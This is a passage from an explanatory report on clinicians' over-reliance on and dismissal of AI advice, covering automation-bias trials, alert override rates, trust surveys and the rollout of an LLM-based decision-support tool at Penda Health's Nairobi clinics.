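A clinic could ask doctors to type a provisional diagnosis before opening the AI output. This would take time in every visit, and writing a diagnosis down might make doctors more reluctant to change it. Some alerts appear only after the doctor has entered a drug or a diagnosis, so the doctor's first answer is already recorded. When a doctor reads an AI summary before meeting the patient, there is no record of what the doctor thought before seeing it.

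Even when a first answer is recorded, researchers still need to know the right answer. The CORA questions came with an answer key, but for a real patient, researchers need a later test result or a review of the case by other doctors, who may disagree with each other.

Override rates, which count how often doctors dismiss an alert or act against it, have both gaps. If doctors in a hypothetical clinic dismiss 90 of 100 alerts, the rate is the same whether all 90 were false alarms, which the doctors were right to dismiss, or 50 of them were correct, which would mean serious under-use. High adherence to alerts, such as the red alerts in the Nairobi clinics, is likewise good only if the alerts are right.

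Reliance on LLM output is also hard to judge because a doctor can accept only part of it. A GP might take a suggested diagnosis, reject the suggested drug and use one sentence of the explanation in a letter to the patient. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting whole answers as accepted or rejected doesn't work for this kind of text. It proposes measuring how much of the text people keep, whether they check it and what happens afterwards.

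The patient record can provide some evidence through a log of views, which shows whether the doctor opened the AI output before placing an order. If the doctor never opened it, it can't have influenced the order, and the doctor missed any useful advice in it. The log can't show whether a doctor who opened the output read it carefully or already had the same idea. Clicks on the sources behind a suggestion are better evidence that the doctor checked it, although a doctor who knows the guideline well doesn't need to click on them.

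For draft notes, researchers can compare the AI's text with the version the doctor signs. A common measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which can be adjusted for length. A low figure could mean that the draft was accurate or that nobody read it. Edit distance also ignores how important each change is. Deleting "no" from "no penicillin allergy" could prevent a dangerous prescription, but this two-letter change counts for far less than rewriting a paragraph for style, which may make no difference to the patient.

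Logs are most useful when someone already knows which AI outputs are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend controlled studies in which researchers insert errors into the output and watch whether people check and correct it. Researchers use written or simulated cases for this because deliberately giving doctors wrong advice about real patients would be unethical.

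## How often do doctors accept wrong AI advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that researchers ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could read advice from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free advice and 22 to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically.

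Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI and could also use their usual reference sources. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

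Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. Another copy of the registry entry, at Syfrah (2025), gives the marking scheme. Participants named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Most items earned one point, but the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and 9 if it was only reasonable, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis lost a large share of the marks.

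| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the reasoning score must have dropped by about 28 points on the other three. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since the errors could not mislead those who didn't.

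However, part of the 14-point gap reflects the lack of correct advice rather than harm to physicians' reasoning from wrong advice. On the cases with planted errors, the comparison group had correct advice available, so even a physician who completely ignored the wrong advice would tend to score lower than one given the right answer. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't measure the harm separately. Because everyone took the 20-hour course, the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

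Wrong advice can also leave doctors less accurate than no advice. In the earlier experiment, when the AI was wrong about a skin image, dermatologists were right 51% of the time before seeing its advice and 44% afterwards, though the scoring counted unsure answers as wrong.

### What the rate is a share of

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond to a working AI's own mistakes, rather than errors planted by the researchers. The team asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first made the estimates without the AI, then repeated them at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on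 about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases, 7% of all estimates made with AI, as the rate of automation bias. They note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

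On average, the estimates were still more accurate with the AI. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A tool can therefore improve doctors' estimates overall even if most of the estimates it moves across a treatment or testing threshold end up on the wrong side.

The 7% figure measures how often over-reliance occurred across all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how well doctors resist wrong advice when they receive it. Calculated the same way, the rate for the dermatology questions in the study by Chanda and colleagues would be about 2%, even though physicians there abandoned a right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them.

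The pathology figure may also include changes that the AI did not cause. Estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise, and a pathologist who first said 28% might say 23% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how many of the 38 changes were ordinary variation.

### Following a wrong suggestion and missing what the AI left out

Suppose a patient is breathless because of a blood clot in the lung, and the AI lists pneumonia and heart failure. A doctor who treats the patient for pneumonia makes an error of commission, while one who rejects both suggestions but never thinks of a clot makes an error of omission. Both doctors would score low in the Pakistani trial, and its published averages don't separate the two kinds of error.

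The clearest examples of omissions, where the AI fails to flag something that is there, come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which the accuracy of people reading scans fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and also when it missed a cancer. A scan the AI leaves unmarked resembles a patient record in which no alert appears.

These two errors call for different precautions. A doctor can check a wrong suggestion against the patient's symptoms. To catch an omission, the doctor has to look for other possibilities unprompted, which takes time even when the AI has missed nothing. The green tick in the Nairobi clinics' tool could make omissions harder to catch than a blank screen would, because it shows the clinician that the software has checked the entry.

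### What makes over-reliance more likely

**Time pressure.** Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only ten seconds per image for half of the estimates. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the wrong answers they switched to were further from the true value under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates overall, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its number.

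With only 19 switches in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. Some earlier experiments outside medicine found that people rely more on automation when short of time, and others found that they rely on it less. A countdown is also different from a full waiting room, where a doctor can spend longer with one patient by taking time from the next.

**Workload and fatigue.** In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, the researchers in Pakistan named tiredness and high patient volume as likely causes of automation bias, but their trial did not vary either. The pathology study varied only time. A doctor may plausibly check less carefully at the end of a long clinic, but these experiments don't test that.

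**Inexperience.** More experienced participants in the pathology study relied less on the AI. The difference between those with under five years of experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the same 0-to-1 scale. More than half of the participants had over 15 years, so experience didn't prevent the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

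Inexperienced doctors may also benefit most from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the LLM's answers were biased, much of that improvement disappeared. Telling junior doctors to distrust AI could therefore deprive them of useful help unless they also learn when the AI is likely to be wrong.

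Pathology participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. Seeing the AI's estimate may have reassured them, or they may have felt confident because it was close to their own. Either way, a doctor who feels sure after reading a suggestion has not necessarily checked it.

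**Difficulty of checking.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can check in seconds whether a patient takes lisinopril. Checking a claim about a rare disease might take longer than the visit, so the doctor may have to accept it, set it aside or look into it later.

Many people worry that LLMs' fluent writing makes their errors persuasive. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces this worry mainly to opinion pieces and surveys, and Sánchez treats the effect as untested. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis either as a polished paragraph or as a bare list. The Pakistani trial used only fluent advice, so it can't show whether the writing mattered.

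The trial in Pakistan used subtle errors but had no comparison group with obvious ones, so it doesn't show whether doctors accept plausible errors more often. The pathology study provides some indirect evidence. Participants gave less weight to the AI when its estimate was further from the truth than their own, but they still moved towards it. They seem to have recognised some of the poor advice without managing to disregard it.

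### Would doctors make the same mistakes in a clinic?

The Pakistani trial put errors in half of one group's cases. Clinics would probably soon stop using an AI tool that was wrong that often, so wrong advice should be rarer there. But doctors in clinics might also be less likely to catch each error, because someone who has seen 50 good suggestions in a row has less reason to check the next one than someone who has noticed two mistakes in six cases. The experiments could therefore overstate the total number of errors that doctors accept and understate the share of wrong advice that they accept.

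Written cases also leave out the patient, who can contradict a wrong suggestion. If an AI summary says that a woman's cough began before she started lisinopril, she might say that it began a week after. The doctor can also examine her, order a test or ask her to return if she gets worse, none of which is possible with a vignette. On the other hand, someone has already selected the relevant facts for a vignette, and doctors can read it without a patient talking to them. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, nearly three times as long as the average consultation at the Kenyan hospital.

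*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written vignettes or structured tasks. Its own simulated consultations were more realistic, and they also showed a sign of over-reliance. When an actor or a computer plays the patient, however, no one is harmed if the doctor is wrong, so participants may check the AI's advice less carefully than they would in practice. They may also check it more carefully because they know that researchers will mark their answers.

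A lower score also doesn't show how many patients would be harmed. Some wrong diagnoses lead to the same treatment as the right one, doctors correct others at a follow-up visit, and a few are fatal. Experiments rarely measure this harm. Strong and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies of AI in treatment decisions and planning measured patients' clinical outcomes.

### When a tool that makes mistakes still helps

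Whether a tool improves diagnosis depends on how often it is wrong and how well doctors resist its errors. In a hypothetical example, a doctor would correctly diagnose 700 of 1,000 patients without help. The AI is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 patients. The doctor's rates of accepting right advice (RAIR) and resisting wrong advice (RSR) are both 60%.

The AI gives correct advice for 900 patients. The doctor's first answer is wrong for 270 of them (30%), and the doctor corrects 162 of these after seeing the advice. The AI gives wrong advice for the other 100 patients. The doctor is initially right about 70 of them but switches to a wrong answer in 28 of those cases. The net gain is 162 − 28 = 134 correct diagnoses.

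As a formula, where e is the AI's error rate and p is the share of patients the doctor would diagnose correctly alone:

net gain per patient = (1 − e) × (1 − p) × RAIR − e × p × (1 − RSR)

The table shows the change in correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients for different error rates, with RAIR still at 60%.

| AI's error rate | Doctor resists 60% of wrong advice | Doctor resists 80% of wrong advice |
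|---|---|---|
| 10% | +134 | +148 |
| 30% | +42 | +84 |
| 50% | −50 | +20 |

The doctor who resists 60% of wrong advice does worse with the tool than without it if the tool is wrong 50% of the time, but gains a lot if it is wrong 10% of the time. An experiment that plants errors in half its cases can therefore measure how doctors respond to wrong advice, but the doctors' average score poorly predicts a tool's effect in a clinic.

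A low AI error rate doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Suppose the 1,000 patients have simple problems and the doctor alone would diagnose 950 of them correctly. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and RAIR and RSR are both 60%, the doctor corrects 27 wrong diagnoses because of the AI but abandons 38 right ones. That is a net loss of 11 correct diagnoses, because the doctor made so few mistakes that the AI could help correct. In practice, the AI would probably also be more accurate on simple problems, which could restore the benefit.

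The formula assumes that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the doctor is. Doctors and AI tools often get the same difficult cases wrong, so doctors correct fewer wrong diagnoses and abandon fewer right ones than the formula predicts. The formula also gives every diagnosis equal weight. In the first example, the benefit disappears if abandoning a right diagnosis does about six times as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevents.

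### Do doctors lose skill by relying on AI?

The calculation treats the doctor's unaided accuracy as fixed, but it may fall if doctors get less practice because the AI does part of the work. They would then be less able to notice the AI's mistakes or to manage when it is unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the live video. Sánchez reviews a 2025 Polish study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before the clinics began using AI routinely and some after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before routine AI use and 22.4% of those after.

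A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. Changes in the patients, the workload or something else in the clinics over the same period could explain the drop. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI caused the drop. Researchers also don't know how AI would have caused it, though *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* mentions changes in endoscopists' focus or gaze as possibilities.

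A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
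|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while using the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the first and last periods, so there was no clear sign that the endoscopists had lost skill or kept a benefit.

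The Norwegian result weakens the case for a large, general loss of skill, but it can't rule out a smaller one. The experienced group's confidence interval allows for a drop from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced group was still learning, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Three of its members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The Norwegian trial counted polyps by size while the Polish study counted adenomas, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

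Both studies are about detecting polyps on video, not using advice in a patient record. An endoscopist who relies on AI may practise visual searching less. A GP who relies on AI summaries may get less practice at taking a history, choosing the next question or thinking of alternative diagnoses. Those skills could decline faster than visual searching, more slowly or not at all. Researchers could test GPs on unaided consultations before they start using such a tool and again after months of use, and compare them with a similar group that never had it.

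## Why do doctors disregard AI advice that is right?

Suppose an AI tool correctly suggests that lisinopril is causing a patient's cough, but her doctor keeps her on it. The doctor may not have seen the suggestion, may have closed it out of habit because most of the tool's earlier messages were useless, or may have read it and not believed it. The doctor may also have believed it but had a reason not to change the drug that day. The prescription is the same in all four cases, but not all of them are mistakes.

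| What happened to the advice | When this is an error | When it may be good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | The advice was important and the doctor had time to open it | Reading everything on the screen would take too much time from the patient |
| Dismissed by habit | This alert was one of the few that mattered | Nearly all alerts of this kind are false and the risk is minor |
| Read and distrusted | The doctor rejected it only because it came from an AI | The doctor knew something the tool didn't, or had seen it fail on similar patients |
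| Believed but not acted on | The doctor put it off and nobody came back to it | The patient declined, couldn't afford it, or was already seeing a specialist about it |

Doctors can miss advice even when it is on the screen. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors said they did not notice some alerts, skimmed others using mental shortcuts, and found others took too much effort to understand. They worried most about patient safety when they had missed or skimmed an alert.

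Unobtrusive alerts seem especially easy to pass over. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in a specialist hospital's prescription-checking system, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and simple reminders stopped about 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the way the alerts were displayed doesn't explain the whole gap. The figures also don't show how many doctors missed the reminders and how many read them and disagreed. Some longer AI output also went unread at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

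### How often doctors override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but older reviews also found high override rates.

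That doesn't mean clinicians ignored 80% of good advice. The rate of inappropriate overrides in the review ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, a range too wide for an average to mean much. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients.

The range is wide partly because alert systems differ. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. Yet when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One pairing of two types of blood thinner produced half of all the alerts.

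*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a more selective system in US primary care, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there overrode 60% of the alerts between 2009 and 2011. Researchers reviewed 496 of these overrides and judged 32% inappropriate, with risks including heart damage and sharp drops in blood pressure. They sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the 32% figure may not apply to their colleagues. Still, it makes sense that an override is more likely to be a mistake when the system produces fewer pointless alerts.

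### Is it fatigue?

Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue, though people often blame it for high override rates. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest looking for a lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately. They also reason that clinicians with alert fatigue would override useful and useless types of alert at similar rates.

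Some clinicians are more selective than that. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this type of drug before. Subtracting those cases from the totals gives a rate of about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians seem to have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug before could take it again. That is sensible if the patient had no trouble with it, but the published figures don't show how many did.

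Overriding alerts out of habit is still dangerous because clinicians can miss the ones that could prevent harm, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns. Some false alarms are malfunctions, and others come from tools that work as designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a malfunction in one hospital system, where a prompt meant for staff admitting a patient also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

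### Why an accurate tool can be wrong most of the time it speaks up

In an invented example, an AI tool looks for blood clots in the lung. It flags 90% of patients who have a clot and clears 95% of those who don't. The table shows its results for 10,000 patients in general practice, where clots are rare, and for 10,000 whom doctors sent to hospital because they suspected a clot.

| | General practice | Suspected clots |
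|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 20 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 18 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 499 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 3.5% | 82% |

The tool is equally good in both places, and it classifies about 95% of the general practice patients correctly. But 9,980 of those patients have no clot and only 20 do, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. A GP who sees two alerts a week would wait about 14 weeks, on average, for a true one.

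Ignoring the alerts could be a serious mistake, even though the GP might reasonably conclude that the tool is useless. If each alert takes two minutes to check, checking all 517 takes about 17 hours and finds 18 clots, or just under an hour per clot. Many doctors would think an hour worthwhile to find a condition that can kill, though it would probably be wasted on a minor drug interaction.

The tool's designers could make it alert less often. Suppose a stricter setting correctly clears 99% of patients without a clot but flags only 60% of those with one. False alerts drop from 499 to about 100, and the share of alerts that are correct rises to 11%, but the tool now misses eight clots instead of two. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* explains that designers often prefer more sensitive settings because missing a dangerous problem can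 do serious harm, and that physicians don't always agree on which alerts are safe to remove.

### Less trust for sicker patients

Doctors who read the advice may still not believe it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, on whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

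| Patient | Respondents who would trust the AI somewhat or strongly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on an ordinary ward | 43 of 57 (75%) | 63–85% |
| Getting worse, on an ordinary ward | 27 of 57 (47%) | 35–60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32–57% |
| Not yet diagnosed, in the emergency department | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32–57% |

The survey was small, but the same people answered all four questions, so it is good evidence that these clinicians trusted AI more for stable patients than for the others. The difference between 47% and 44% is two people, which is too few to show how trust differs among the three less stable groups.

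The Atlanta survey's percentages are a poor guide to clinicians elsewhere. Respondents were volunteers from one health system, 12 of them were nurses, and nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation. Only 22 had used AI in clinical practice. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations. The Atlanta survey also asked about imagined situations, so it can't show that clinicians would reject correct advice about a real, critically ill patient.

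Some of this caution may be wise, because a wrong decision can do more harm to a critically ill patient and there is less time to correct it. Clinicians also doubted the data the AI would use. "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs," an emergency physician told Darla and colleagues.

Yet doctors weren't always less interested in AI when decisions were harder. When Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through a case of septic shock, the clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, but more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five clinicians are too few to establish a general pattern. These five may have felt that they didn't need help with the routine steps.

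### After the AI makes a mistake

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, which was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was right.

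Participants rejected 16.5% of right recommendations and accepted 50% of wrong ones. The first figure counts missing answers as rejections and drops to 13.2% when they are excluded. Participants still trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones, so they had some sense of which advice was poor.

The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust dropped from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth. Participants gave the fifth rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so something about the case or the advice must have made them doubtful.

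After that, trust ended at 3.21 in this set of cases but recovered in the other, from 3.54 on the fifth case to 4.32 on the last. The two sets contained different cases and only one had a time limit, so we can't tell what caused the difference. Experiencing the AI's mistakes didn't make most participants reject everything it suggested, since 53 of the 68 still accepted its correct recommendation on case 17, late in the experiment.

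The AI in this pilot was wrong more than half the time, so losing trust in it was reasonable. It would be more worrying if doctors gave up on a good tool after one mistake. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust fell sharply after an error, even though the AI was still performing as well as expected. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments in which people who began with a poorly performing system were slow to trust it again after it improved.

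A bad tool may damage trust in other tools. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 64 staff at Norwegian clinics that test nerve and muscle function. Some wrote that working with poor AI systems had made them trust clinical AI less in general. However, they were recalling their own reactions, and nobody measured their trust before and after.

Doctors can also keep believing an AI that is wrong. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly labelled imaginary patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results, which showed that the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but they still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

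These findings are compatible if an error damages trust only when the doctor recognises it. Participants in the pilot were told in a message whether the AI was right, while the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had to work it out from a series of results. Doctors in clinics often get even less information, because a patient who recovers or goes elsewhere may never come back. Obvious but harmless mistakes could therefore reduce doctors' trust in a tool more than serious mistakes that nobody notices.

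### Advice that doctors believe but don't follow

Doctors can believe an alert and still have practical reasons not to follow it. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* lists reasons physicians give for overriding alerts, including that they already know about the problem or are monitoring the effects of a drug combination. If an alert suggests a drug for a patient with high blood pressure, the doctor may want to measure the blood pressure again or talk to the patient first, may know that the patient can't tolerate the drug, or may think that another doctor should handle it.

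Doctors have good reason to ignore an alert that recommends a drug the patient can't tolerate, and the advice was arguably never right for that patient. Overriding an alert in order to measure the blood pressure again is also sensible, provided someone does measure it. Leaving the problem to another doctor is safe only if that doctor knows about it. An override reason doesn't show whether anyone followed up, so the record may look the same whether the problem was dealt with or forgotten.

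Doctors may also worry about what their colleagues will think. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system. Each clinician read one of three versions of a story in which a physician recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes, then rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The recommendation was the same in every version.

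Clinicians rated the physician's skill at 5.93 when the story didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main source of the decision. The drop in the rating was therefore a little over half smaller when AI was used only as a check. Ratings of overall competence were almost the same. Yet the same clinicians thought AI was somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, rating it 4.30 out of 7, and they rated a version customised for their own institution at 4.96.

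Because Yang and colleagues randomly assigned the stories, the mention of AI very likely caused the lower ratings. But none of the stories described a physician who looked the answer up in a textbook or asked a specialist, so physicians who used AI may have been rated lower partly for needing help of any kind. The clinicians were volunteers at one institution who answered in August and September 2024. Attitudes may have softened since then as more doctors have started using AI.

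A good reputation brings a doctor referrals and respect, so a penalty like this gives doctors a reason to avoid AI or hide that they use it. A doctor might ask a chatbot in a separate window and leave it out of the note, even if the record has a tool that can see the patient's medicines. Colleagues reading the note then can't tell which conclusions came from an AI and may need checking. The clinic would also have trouble learning how well the advice works. Yang and colleagues measured opinions of an imaginary physician, not whether anyone changed their own use of AI, so their study doesn't show that doctors react this way, though it is plausible. Fear of liability could also discourage open use.

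### Are experts simply averse to algorithms?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who write that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion and that it is strongest in highly trained experts such as physicians. One co-author runs a health technology company, Curai Health, and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, so both have a financial interest in the argument.

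The 75% is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how many doctors are averse to algorithms or how much good advice they reject. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than they were. Aversion could cause that, but so could difficulty in telling good advice from bad. For example, a doctor who likes AI but picks at random between its answer and their own when the two differ would do worse than a more accurate AI.

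We can separate these explanations by comparing how doctors respond to right and wrong advice. A doctor who is averse to AI should rarely accept either. The dermatologists judging skin images came close to this, accepting about 10% of the right advice that contradicted them and 14% of the wrong advice.

The physicians using CORA accepted 64% of its correct advice and 35% of its incorrect advice, so they were willing to take advice from it and had some ability to tell right from wrong. Choudhury and colleagues' participants showed a similar pattern, though most were nurses and none recorded an answer before seeing the AI's.

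Some doctors are probably averse to AI, including many of the third of Danish physicians who practically ignored it. But an average can combine a few doctors who reject all AI advice with many who accept too much of it. Encouraging all of them to trust AI more might help those who reject it but lead the others to accept even more wrong advice. For doctors who already read the advice and sometimes follow it, a quick way to check whether it is right would probably help more than encouraging them to trust it.

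## What happened when AI advice was built into the record of working clinics?

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Since 2024 its patient record has included AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to comment on the visit. Four studies have tracked how Penda's clinicians used the comments, and two also tracked patient outcomes.

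Most of the clinicians are clinical officers rather than doctors. They diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship, and they may have more to gain from advice than doctors do.

### The version that clinicians had to ask for

In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button in the record, chose what they wanted feedback on and read the model's answer. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers 258,106 visits over eight months of that year. Clinicians used AI Consult in 21.7% of them, and monthly use rose from 4% to 47%. Korom and colleagues reported use in about 60% of visits, perhaps because they counted a later period.

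Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that clinicians didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need the help. Interviews and focus groups with 42 staff for the mixed-methods evaluation produced similar findings. Clinicians largely believed the advice, but whether they asked for it depended on how complex the case seemed. The evaluation warns that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to call up.

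The AI advice also carried some risk. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians changed their notes in only 38%. The reviewers judged a recommendation actively harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final note, a higher rate than the 38% of all cases in which notes changed. However, in 118 cases clinicians fully removed a risk that was present in their first draft.

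Penda's own team had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the tool changed between the two reviews or, more likely, the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as harmful.

### How the second version works

Penda relaunched AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for its advice. Each time a clinician moves on from a key field, the record sends the notes so far to the model, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average.

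Green means no concerns, yellow means a moderate concern, and red means a safety concern. After acknowledging a red alert, clinicians can leave the decision unchanged. If they change it, the model checks again and may return a different colour.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

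Penda made missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the history set off so many red alerts in early testing that Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda added the green tick late in the design because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

### Two visits

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) includes an extract from the real record of a patient who had been vomiting. A rapid test for streptococcus, the most common bacterial cause of a sore throat, was negative, and a blood count showed a low haemoglobin of 9.9 and unusually small red cells. The clinician entered one diagnosis, acute bacterial tonsillitis.

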